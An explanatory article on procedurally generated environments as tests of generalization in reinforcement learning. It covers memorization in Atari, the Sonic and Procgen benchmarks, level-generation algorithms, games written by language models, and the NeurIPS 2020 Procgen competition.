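# Procedurally generated environments as tests of generalization in reinforcement learning

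## What a procedurally generated testbed is and why researchers use one

A procedurally generated environment is a simulator or game whose levels, such as individual mazes or dungeons, are created by a program instead of a designer. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, train an agent on some of these levels and test it on others to see whether it has learned to play the game in general or only the levels it practised on. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments, describes a shift in the field from pursuing high scores in deterministic games to procedural generation and open-ended exploration.

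### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts in an environment, such as a maze. At each step the agent receives an observation, perhaps a picture of the corridor ahead, and picks an action, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, which is the full situation at that moment, including where the agent stands and which doors are open. The agent also receives a number called the reward, which might be 10 for reaching the exit and −1 for touching a trap. An episode runs from the start until the agent finishes, dies or runs out of time, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. An agent that touches two traps before reaching the exit has a return of 8. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most work on these testbeds, the policy is a neural network, and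 training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

During training, most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is slightly below 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent an incentive to reach it sooner. Researchers usually report scores without the discount.

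The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the agent's observation doesn't reveal the state, as when two corridors look alike in a maze with a first-person view, the process is "partially observable". The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

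The basic reinforcement learning task does not require a separate environment for testing. People who train a classifier on labelled photographs routinely test it on a separate set, but the classic reinforcement learning benchmarks evaluate a policy in the same environment it was trained in, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

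### Memorized scores in Atari games

The best known of these benchmarks is the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same button presses always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore score well by memorizing a good sequence of presses.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how well a program can score without learning anything about what the picture on the screen means. Some of them had written such a program, the Brute, which stores every history it has been through in a tree and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of its day on 45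 of 55 games.

Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the environment ignore the agent's new action with probability 0.25 at every time step and repeat the previous one. A memorized sequence of 20 presses, each different from the one before, then runs unaltered about 0.3% of the time. In the game Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while that of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's did not fall.

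So sticky actions can expose an agent that ignores the screen, but they are much less effective against one that uses the screen and has learned only the particular situations in its training levels. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on small gridworld mazes where the best possible return was 2.1. Agents trained on ten mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones. These overfitted agents still scored high on their training mazes when the researchers added sticky actions. A repeated action moves the agent by a square or so, and the networks could handle that without special training.

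In a stricter test, the same team randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, so the same object could be good in one maze and bad in the next, with no rule to learn. Agents still earned a reward of about 2.0 when trained on 1,000 such mazes, which they could only have done by memorizing each maze. Adding sticky actions during training did not prevent this memorization.

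In more recent work on Atari with similar results, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames and altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory, mostly to make them easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally tracks the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. In the altered version, the paddle stands still whenever the ball approaches the agent. In the altered Freeway, where a chicken must cross a road, the cars stop. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 games, though its average across a larger set of variations stayed above that of expert humans. Ordinary people who had practised the original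 game for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15. The agents had learned cues that hold only in the original game, rather than memorized sequences of presses, and they lose no score for this on a benchmark that never changes the game.

### The Sonic benchmark

A more direct remedy is to reserve some levels for testing. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) criticized the field for tending to "train on the test set" and introduced a benchmark built from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. Eleven of its 58 levels are used only for testing. Each test level comes from a zone (a themed part of the game) that also has other levels, so the test levels have mostly familiar objects and textures in new layouts.

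An agent may train on the other 47 levels without a time limit. It then plays each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of game time, and may keep learning as it plays. Its score is the average return over all the episodes in that period. Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed. The test therefore rewards quick adaptation, whereas a zero-shot test would allow no further training on the new level.

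| Player | Practice on the training levels | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 |
| PPO | yes | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 |
| PPO | none | 1,489 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard baseline algorithm on later suites, and Rainbow is an improved DQN. Practice on the training levels doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned carried over, but the best result with practice beat the best result without it by only 14%. JERK is a short script that takes no input from the screen. It runs right, jumps now and then, backs up when it gets stuck, and replays its best sequences more and more often. It beat PPO trained from scratch, even though the benchmark has its own version of sticky actions. A million steps on one unchanging level give an agent many chances to memorize it, and Nichol and colleagues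 listed this among the possible weaknesses of their design.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) argued that neither remedy went far enough. They considered sticky actions a superficial fix because the agent still meets nearly identical states repeatedly. Sonic has separate training and test levels, but so few of them that agents struggled to generalize and progress was hard to measure.

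In one experiment, researchers fixed the order of the levels in each of 16 generated games. Every episode began on level one, success led to the next level, and failure ended the episode, roughly as in an Atari game. Agents became competent on the first several levels of most games but seldom got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though the training curve had shown steady progress.

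A program can generate thousands of game levels, more than designers could draw by hand. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with levels generated this way. Procgen, a suite of 16 games that grew out of CoinRun, uses the same approach.

### Levels, generators and seeds

A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a maze with a particular set of walls and an exit. The generator is the program that produces levels. Its choices, such as where to put a wall or which colour to give a door, look random, but the computer derives them all from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same level every time, so researchers can easily set up and share a split between training and test levels. For example, they can train on seeds 0 to 199 and keep the rest for testing. Researchers also use "seed" to mean a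 repeated training run with different random choices in the learning algorithm, but here it always means the number used to generate a level.

The level distribution is the set of levels that a generator can produce, with the probability of each. A level's context is the information that defines it, either a seed or a list of parameters such as maze size and gravity. Each context yields its own Markov decision process, so the agent faces what Murphy describes as a sequence of related processes from a common distribution.

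What counts as "one environment" is partly a matter of choice. Irpan and Song distinguish two levels of failure to generalize. A policy may memorize a few seeds of a game and fail on the others, or it may handle every seed of that game and fail on a similar game. Most testbeds built on seeds alone test only for the first kind of failure.

### The generalization gap

The usual measure of that failure is the generalization gap. Irpan and Song define it, for a policy π trained on *n* levels with contexts θ₁ to θₙ, as the expected value of

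$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Theta}\left[R_{\theta}(\pi)\right]$$

where R_θ(π) is the policy's expected return on the level with context θ, and Θ is the level distribution. The first term is the average return on the training levels. The second is the average over everything the generator can produce. "Expected value" is there because the *n* training levels are themselves a random draw, and another draw would give a somewhat different gap.

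Suppose an agent trains on four levels and its average returns on them are 10, 9, 10 and 7. The first term is 36 / 4 = 9. The generator can produce too many levels to test them all, so the researcher estimates the second term from a sample. If the agent's returns on five new levels are 8, 2, 0, 6 and 4, they average 4, and the estimated gap is 9 − 4 = 5. An estimate from five levels is rough, but the researcher can improve it by generating more, which takes only computing time.

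The simplest mazes of Zhang and colleagues show what happens to the gap as the training set grows:

| Training mazes | Return on training mazes | Return on new mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

All four groups of agents have the same perfect training score (second column), so only their scores on the new mazes distinguish them. The table may also help explain why generalizing was so hard in Sonic, a much richer game with 47 training levels.

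### The parts of a testbed

A procedurally generated testbed has six parts, and each can spoil the result in its own way.

- The generator is the program itself. It may produce levels that no player can finish, which drags down every score; Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen's levels are solvable but do not guarantee it.
- The controls are the settings a researcher can reach, from a bare seed to the number of monsters. With a seed alone, a researcher can see that an agent fails on new levels but cannot change one factor at a time to find out why, which is the main objection of Kirk and colleagues to purely generated benchmarks.
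- The split fixes which levels the agent trains on. Too few and it memorizes them; too many and the gap closes, leaving little to compare.
- The training budget is the amount of practice allowed. If researchers count it in episodes, the better agents get extra practice, because in many games, as Machado and colleagues note, good players' episodes last longer.
- The score turns returns into a figure for comparison. If that figure is the generalization gap alone, an agent that acts at random does splendidly, since it is equally bad everywhere and has a gap of about zero.
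- The test levels have a source, which may be the training generator, a different one or a human designer. Levels from the training generator may be little more than familiar pieces in a new order, and an agent that handles them may still fail elsewhere: Justesen and colleagues, who tested across different level distributions in 2018, found strong overfitting to the training set.

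## How level generators work

A typical generator uses the seed to start a stream of pseudorandom numbers, then lays out walls and floors, places objects and picks textures. Some generators also check that a player can finish the level. Each of these steps affects how often each kind of level appears, and therefore what a score on held-out levels measures.

### From a seed to a level

A pseudorandom number generator is a formula that turns each number into the next. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on (5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6). Real formulas use much larger numbers but work in the same way.

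The level program takes numbers from this stream in a fixed order. The first might set the size of a maze, the next few its walls, and a later one the position of the exit. If a programmer adds one more draw near the start, say for the colour of the sky, every later decision gets a different number and seed 7 produces a different level. Two teams that train on "seeds 0 to 199" therefore have the same training set only if they use the same version of the generator.

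A seed can control more than the layout of a single map. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a survival game built for reinforcement learning. Crafter combines an initial seed with the episode number to seed each episode, so the initial seed determines the sequence of worlds. In Chaser, Procgen's version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, the level seed also determines the enemies' seemingly random moves during play.

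Textures usually affect only how a level looks. Procgen's generators choose the background and the look of the objects. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which the agent climbs from floor to floor, has five visual themes, from "Ancient" to "Future", and varies the direction, intensity and colour of the light. These changes don't move the exit, but an agent that has learned to base its actions on a particular background will fail when the background changes.

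### Scattered objects, mazes and caves

The simplest layout method is random placement under constraints. For each object, the program draws a random position, checks it against a list of rules and draws again if the position breaks one. In Procgen's Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds, no object may start next to the player. In Jumper, two spikes may not stand side by side, because together they could block a passage. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train a simulated wheeled robot, with circles and polygons placed far enough apart for the robot to pass between them.

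Procgen's Maze and Heist use Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a spanning tree, a network that connects every cell without forming a loop. It starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. A 3 × 3 maze starts with 12 inner walls, and the algorithm always removes eight, one fewer than the number of cells. This leaves exactly one route between any two cells.

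Such a maze is always solvable, but a wrong turn leads to a dead end and the agent has to walk back. Chaser's generator removes further walls until no dead ends remain. Jestel and colleagues build their mazes with a similar method, Prim's algorithm, and made the share of extra walls to remove adjustable.

Caves need a less regular method. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every square changes at once according to the state of the squares around it. The program fills the grid with random walls and then smooths it. Under one common rule, a square becomes wall if at least five of the nine squares in the 3 × 3 block centred on it are wall, and floor otherwise. Squares outside the grid count as wall. Here is one pass on a small grid, with # for wall and a dot for floor:

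```
Before            After one pass

. . # # . . .     # . # # # . #
. . . # # . .     . . # # . . .
# . # # . . #     . . . # # . #
. . . # . # .     # . # # . . #
. # # . # . .     # # # # # # #
```

The wall at the left end of the third row turns into floor because its block contains only four walls, counting itself and the three squares outside the grid. The fifth square in the same row starts as floor, but its block contains five walls, so it turns into wall. The pass gathers the scattered walls into clumps and leaves two unconnected caves of seven squares each.

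Nothing in the rule prevents this, so designers have to add something that does. Cellular automata generate the levels in Jumper and in CaveFlyer, where the player steers a spaceship through tunnels. Cobbe and colleagues start Jumper's automaton from a maze-like structure instead of pure noise, and roughen long vertical walls so that the player always has ledges to climb.

### Rooms, terrain and grammars

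A program can make a dungeon of rooms joined by corridors by drawing random rectangles, discarding any that overlap an earlier room, and digging a corridor from each new room to the previous one. Every room can then be reached from every other. Procgen's Dodgeball uses a related method that builds room-like structures recursively. Jestel and colleagues start from the corridors. Their program scatters points, links neighbouring ones, and picks a spanning tree that keeps them all connected. It then deletes some of the links outside the tree and widens the remaining links into passages. MiniHack, a toolkit built on the dungeon game NetHack, has a description language in which researchers can fix some parts of a dungeon level and randomize others.

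Outdoor terrain should change gradually, so that water forms lakes rather than scattered squares. Generators achieve this with noise functions. In the simplest kind, the program assigns random heights to widely spaced points and interpolates between them. If two points four squares apart have heights 0.2 and 0.8, the squares from the first to the second have heights 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. If water lies below 0.3, mountains start at 0.6 and grass lies between, these squares become water, grass, grass, mountain and mountain. Crafter uses a more refined function, OpenSimplex noise, on a 64 × 64 grid to decide where its lakes, grasslands, forests and caves go. It then places each kind of object in the right kind of area, such as skeletons in caves, with equal probability at every location there.

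A grammar, a set of rules for replacing one part of a structure with a larger one, gives control over the order in which things must happen, which noise does not. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) starts each floor as a graph of two linked rooms, the start and the exit. One rule might insert a locked door between them and a key before it; another might add a puzzle room. A "recipe" fixes the sequence of rules but lets each be applied a random number of times, and higher floors have more complex recipes. Each room is also labeled with the number of locked doors in front of it, which helps to keep a key on the near side of its door.

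A second grammar turns this graph into a grid of rooms, and templates of at most 5 × 5 squares fill the rooms. Some squares in a template specify an exact item, while others specify a category from which the program picks an item. The program therefore has a workable floor plan before it places any walls, which is hard to achieve with noise or a cellular automaton.

### Wave function collapse

Wave function collapse, which the game developer Maxim Gumin released in 2016, fits tiles together according to rules about which may be neighbours. Despite the name, borrowed from quantum mechanics, Karth and Smith (2017), in *WaveFunctionCollapse is Constraint Solving in the Wild*, show that it belongs to a familiar family of methods for filling in variables without breaking any rule. It works as follows:

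1. Every square of the grid starts with all tiles possible.
2. The program finds the undecided square with the lowest entropy, roughly the one with the least doubt about its tile, and picks one of its remaining tiles at random.
3. It removes any tile that no longer fits from the neighbouring squares, then from their neighbours, until nothing changes.
4. It returns to step 2 until every square has one tile.

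Suppose the tiles are water, sand and grass, and water may not touch grass. In a row of three squares, choosing water for the first rules out grass for the second. If the program then chooses grass for the third, the second can only be sand.

Step 3 compares only neighbouring squares, so it can miss that a larger group of them has no joint solution. When that happens, some square eventually has no tile left, and Gumin's version has to start again because it can't undo a choice. On large grids, restarting can almost always fail. *Model Synthesis and Modifying in Blocks* (BorisTheBrave, 2021) shows a difficult set of tiles for which the chance of filling a 30 × 30 × 10 grid is tiny. Even if each of the grid's 9,000 cells independently had only a 0.1% chance of causing a dead end, about one run in 8,000 would succeed.

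A program can instead backtrack, returning to the last good state and trying something else, but it may spend a very long time on variations of a partial solution that can never work. Visiting the squares in another order does not prevent failure either. Merrell's earlier method, which inspired Gumin's, fills the grid row by row, and Merrell (2021) reports that both methods can fail.

The best-known use of wave function collapse in reinforcement learning is XLand, DeepMind's family of 3D worlds and games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, used the algorithm to assemble ramps and floors of different heights. Tiles that fit their neighbours can still form disconnected areas, so the generator keeps the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area. It then samples object positions from a probability map, which a small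 fixed network computes from features such as position and height.

### Checking that a level can be solved

Rejection sampling is the general way to enforce a rule that the layout method doesn't guarantee. The program generates a level, tests it, discards it if it fails, and tries again. If one level in 100 passes, the program generates 100 on average for each one it keeps. Testing whether a maze's exit can be reached takes little computation. The program marks the starting square, then keeps marking open squares next to marked ones until there are none left to mark. The level passes if the exit is marked.

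How much of a level the program redraws after a rule violation can also change the level distribution, even when the rule and the possible levels stay the same. Suppose the program must put two monsters in a row of four squares but not next to each other. The three valid arrangements are squares 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 4. If the program redraws both monsters after a violation, each arrangement has a probability of 1/3. If it keeps the first monster and redraws only the second, the probabilities are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8.

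Procgen relies mainly on construction to make its levels solvable. Climber and Ninja, for example, add platforms one at a time, each within reach, and Heist places its locks and keys so that the level can be solved. If Cobbe and colleagues are right that over 99% of the levels are solvable, the rest have little effect on average scores. In Maze, where finding the cheese earns a reward of 10, a 1% share of impossible levels would lower the best possible average from 10 to 9.9.

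In Kinetix, a 2D physics environment, the share of bad levels is far larger. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generate levels from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The generator adds one shape at a time and tries to reject any that would overlap an existing shape. It ensures that each level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It then simulates the level with everything switched off and discards it if the green and blue shapes touch.

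One run with the motors off can prove that a level is trivial, but proving that a level is unsolvable would require ruling out every sequence of motor commands. Matthews and colleagues call this "largely intractable", and say that most randomly sampled levels are either trivial or unsolvable. They leave the filtering to a level-selection method that trains the agent on levels it solves some of the time. That method discards unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that the agent hasn't yet solved.

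### Searching for levels and learning to make them

A program can search for good levels instead of discarding bad ones. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used quality diversity, a method that searches for a collection of valid levels that differ in chosen ways. For mazes, they set up a table with the number of wall squares along one side and the length of the agent's path along the other. The program proposes a maze, runs a trained agent in it and finds the matching cell. A solvable maze scores 1 and an unsolvable one 0, and the program stores the new maze if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. It bases its next proposals on the mazes already in the table.

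Running the agent takes the most computation, because its behaviour varies and each maze needs 50 episodes to assess. Bhatt and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which squares the agent would visit and how well it would do, and ran the agent only on a selection of the mazes that looked promising. This method found more varied collections of mazes than earlier search methods did. However, the variety is relative to one agent. A maze that sends this agent on a long detour may be easy for another, so a test set made this way is better suited to studying one agent than to ranking several.

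Their second experiment, on *Super Mario* levels, also used a learned generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a neural network trained to turn a list of random numbers into something that resembles its training examples. A generated level can resemble a playable one and still be impossible to complete, so they searched for inputs that produced levels a path-planning program could complete. Other researchers have built learned generators from Markov chains, recurrent networks and reinforcement learning.

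### Generators written by language models

All these methods need someone to program the game, which language models can now do. *PlayTrain*, by Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of a game and instructions on the required format. The model returns a single JavaScript file of a few hundred lines, including a function that resets the game from a given seed. People can play the game in a browser, and agents can train on the same code.

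The team generated copies of 16 Procgen games and eight Atari games, several variants, and versions of two commercial games, *VVVVVV* and *Downwell*. One variant of *Breakout* has three balls and smaller bricks, and a variant of *Frostbite* moves the Arctic setting to a jungle but keeps the same rules. One prompt is usually enough to make a variant. When run without a browser, the copies are faster than the originals on all eight Atari games and 14 of the 16 Procgen games.

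An automatic script checks that the game in each file produces proper observations, then plays the same random actions in two separate copies and requires identical pictures throughout. Every game passed at the first attempt. Neither check shows that the levels are solvable or that they come up as often as in the original, so a score on PlayTrain's CoinRun is not directly comparable with one on Procgen's. Truong and colleagues rely on people to play the game and ask the model for corrections.

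Twenty people each played eight of the games for 100 seconds per game, which provides some evidence that the games are playable. Agents trained with PPO or IMPALA matched the average human score in six of the eight. In one of those six, the copy of CoinRun, only IMPALA matched it, after 81 million steps. Neither algorithm matched it in *VVVVVV* or the copy of CaveFlyer.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, automated more of the checking. From a one-line theme, a language model writes a description of a text-based game and then a structured specification. Coding agents turn this into the game, a level generator and a validator, and repair their own errors. Each game then has to pass three tests:

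| Test | What it requires | Games left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | a simple agent can play briefly without a crash | 90 |
| Level generation | the generator reliably makes levels that the validator accepts | 87 |
| Reliability | a weaker language model does not consistently outscore a stronger one | 65 |

Each game cost $4.12 on average. When people reviewed the themes first, 80% of the games passed all three tests, compared with 60% without review. Zhang, Peng and colleagues then picked 36 games with 358 levels, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard.

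The third test catches games whose rewards are close to random, but it relies on the stronger model doing better, so it would also reject a sound game at which the weaker model happened to be better. The validator only estimates the highest possible reward, and agents occasionally beat the estimate.

A language model that generates games can easily change their difficulty by accident. Eight of the 36 games have misleading descriptions, so poison might heal and water might harm. Seven language models averaged 40.7% of the maximum reward on these games and 34.9% on the ordinary ones. But reversing only the wording of ordinary games lowered scores by 68.8%. The misleading games were probably simpler in other ways, which hid the effect they were meant to test.

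A generator can also target a known weakness. *TRACE* (2026) uses a prompt to request a seeded environment in which a language model can practise a skill it lacks. The prompt includes a description of the skill and examples of the model's failures.

### Same levels, different probabilities

Designers often advertise the number of levels a generator can make, which is easy to inflate. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, apply the idea to research tasks for AI agents, such as inventing a better training algorithm. A short configuration file says which of *m* parts of the code the agent may change and which of *d* datasets serve for development, for testing or not at all. With *b* versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

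$$6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

where the 6 stands for three kinds of goal times two starting points. Two parts, three datasets and one version already give 6 × 3 × 12 = 216 tasks, and the full system reaches about 100 billion. Many of these differ by a single setting.

The probability of each level matters more than the number of possible levels. A 2 × 2 grid has 4 possible spanning-tree mazes, a 3 × 3 grid has 192 and a 4 × 4 grid has 100,352. One generator might choose among the three sizes with equal probability and then choose a maze of that size. Another might choose uniformly among all 100,548 mazes. Both can produce the same levels, but the second produces a 4 × 4 maze 99.8% of the time. An agent that solves every smaller maze but no 4 × 4 maze would succeed on 67% of the first generator's levels and 0.2% of the second's. Procgen's Maze chooses the size uniformly from 3 × 3 to 25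 × 25, so an agent's average score includes many small mazes.

A small change in the code can also change which skill the test requires. CaveFlyer's generator normally removes passages that don't lead to the goal. Cobbe and colleagues offer a variant with larger caves that keeps these passages, in which an agent has to remember where it has been. They describe such variants as dramatically more difficult. Levels made by different methods can differ even more. The robots that Jestel and colleagues trained among scattered obstacles reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes.

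## Procgen: training on 200 levels and testing on new ones

Procgen grew out of a single game, CoinRun, and an experiment on how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past saws, chasms and pacing enemies to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward. It is always at the right end, and researchers later tested the effect of this by moving it. An episode ends when the player takes the coin or touches an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

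### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. The paper then tested every agent on new levels without further training, averaged the results over 10,000 episodes, and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

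Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels. In the small gridworld mazes of Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 levels nearly eliminated the gap between training and test performance, so the number an agent needs depends heavily on the game.

To compare ways of reducing overfitting, the researchers fixed the training set at 500 levels, where agents overfit substantially. Several standard techniques from image classification helped, including penalizing large network weights (L2 regularization) and covering random rectangles of the picture with a random colour. Combining them helped only slightly more than using one. Randomness in the agent's actions helped most, whether the environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one or the researchers raised PPO's bonus for unpredictable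 behaviour. But the agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, so the comparison isn't quite even.

### Sixteen games and two protocols

Cobbe and colleagues built 15 more games because results on one game can't show whether a method works in general. They aimed for the variety of the Atari collection, with generated levels in every game. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. StarPilot and BossFight are shooting games, and in FruitBot a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit.

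In every game the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions, so the same training program works for the whole suite. Some actions do nothing in some games. The default versions need little or no memory, and the baseline agents see only the current image. Procgen's CoinRun is considerably harder than the original, which drew the player's velocity onto the image, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

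Each game has an easy and a hard mode. The names refer to the level distribution, and both modes contain levels of very different difficulty. The recommended protocols for testing generalization are as follows:

| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Test levels | full distribution | full distribution |
| Computation per game with PPO | about 24 GPU-hours | about 3 GPU-hours |

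The full distribution includes the training levels, but they almost never come up in a test because there are billions of possible seeds. A second pair of protocols measures sample efficiency (how quickly agents learn), with both training and testing on the full distribution.

Cobbe and colleagues took the figure of 200 million steps from Atari research and call it arbitrary. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize with about that many, so better methods can still show an improvement.

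The easy version with 200 levels has since become the usual one, most likely because it needs less computing time. Comparing four methods on all 16 games, with five training runs per method on each game, takes 320 runs. These take 7,680 GPU-hours in hard mode and 960 in easy mode, which is 40 days versus five on eight GPUs. Cobbe and colleagues offered the easy mode for people with limited computing power, although they ran most of their own experiments in hard mode.

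### Normalized return

A good return is 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish, so a plain average across games would mostly reflect the games with large rewards. Procgen's summary score therefore rescales the return *R* in each game before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

To find *R*min, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with the picture blanked out and recorded its return. This can differ from a random agent's return because a blind agent can still learn which actions tend to bring reward. *R*max is roughly the best possible return, which in most games follows from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they averaged the highest achievable reward over many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent after eight billion steps, 40 times the usual number in hard mode.

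In easy CoinRun, *R*min is 5 and *R*max is 10. An agent that takes the coin in 80% of new levels has an average return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. The blind agent reaches the coin in about half of the levels, presumably by running right and jumping, and has a normalized return of 0. An agent that takes the coin in 40% of levels gets −0.2. The constants make a large difference in games like this one, where a raw success rate of 80% overstates the agent's skill.

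### How many levels Procgen takes

In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on new levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap, compared with the 500 used in the hard protocol and the 200 in the easy one. The standard test therefore measures what agents can learn from too few levels, and an agent that does poorly on it might do well with more.

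In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. In supervised learning, such as image classification, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of every difficulty, and an agent that learns something general from the easy ones can use it on the hard ones.

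Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In each of eight games, they trained PPO agents on a single hard level where random play almost never finds a reward. The agents had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps, although PPO makes good progress on the same games when it trains on many levels. The experiment with a fixed order of levels shows a related problem, since its agents spent most of their practice on the same few levels.

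The team also compared four neural networks. The smallest, a three-layer network common in Atari research, almost completely failed to train on Procgen. The other three were versions of a 15-layer network first used with the IMPALA algorithm, at standard width, twice that width and four times that width. Wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels after training on 500 levels. The earlier CoinRun experiments had also suggested that larger networks generalize better, although one might expect them to memorize more. Of the algorithms tested, PPO was more consistent across the suite than Rainbow.

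### The 2020 competition

Researchers can tune a method to a benchmark's public games, and testing on new levels does not prevent this. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 conference that addressed this problem with four unreleased games, Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Contestants submitted training code, and the organizers ran it from scratch on each game. Agents could therefore train on the unreleased games before being tested on them, but the contestants had designed their training methods without seeing those games.

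Each agent had only 8 million steps, about a third of the budget in the easy protocol, and two hours on a single V100 GPU. In the generalization track, it also had only 200 training levels. The organizers tested it on 1,000 random levels of each game, averaged the normalized returns over all 20 games, and counted the best of three trials. Of the 545 people who registered, 18 reached the final, in ten teams.

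| Entry | Base algorithm | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 (1st) | 0.768 (1st) |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 (2nd) | 0.670 (7th) |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 (8th) | 0.734 (2nd) |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) extends PPO by splitting training into two alternating phases. P3O makes more use of past experience. Schapke's entry ranked second with unlimited levels and eighth with only 200, while MSRL's rose from seventh to second. Learning fast and generalizing well from few levels are evidently different strengths, even on the same games.

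MSRL scored 2.6 times as high as the baseline while keeping the basic PPO algorithm. The team added a weight penalty, enlarged the network and searched systematically for good training settings. Almost all the finalists reported large gains from tuning, so a new method in a Procgen paper may beat PPO simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

### Separate networks for acting and predicting

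PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. In the usual baseline, both use the same network to interpret the picture. Two 2021 papers, one on PPG and one by Raileanu and Fergus, reported that separate networks improve both learning speed and generalization.

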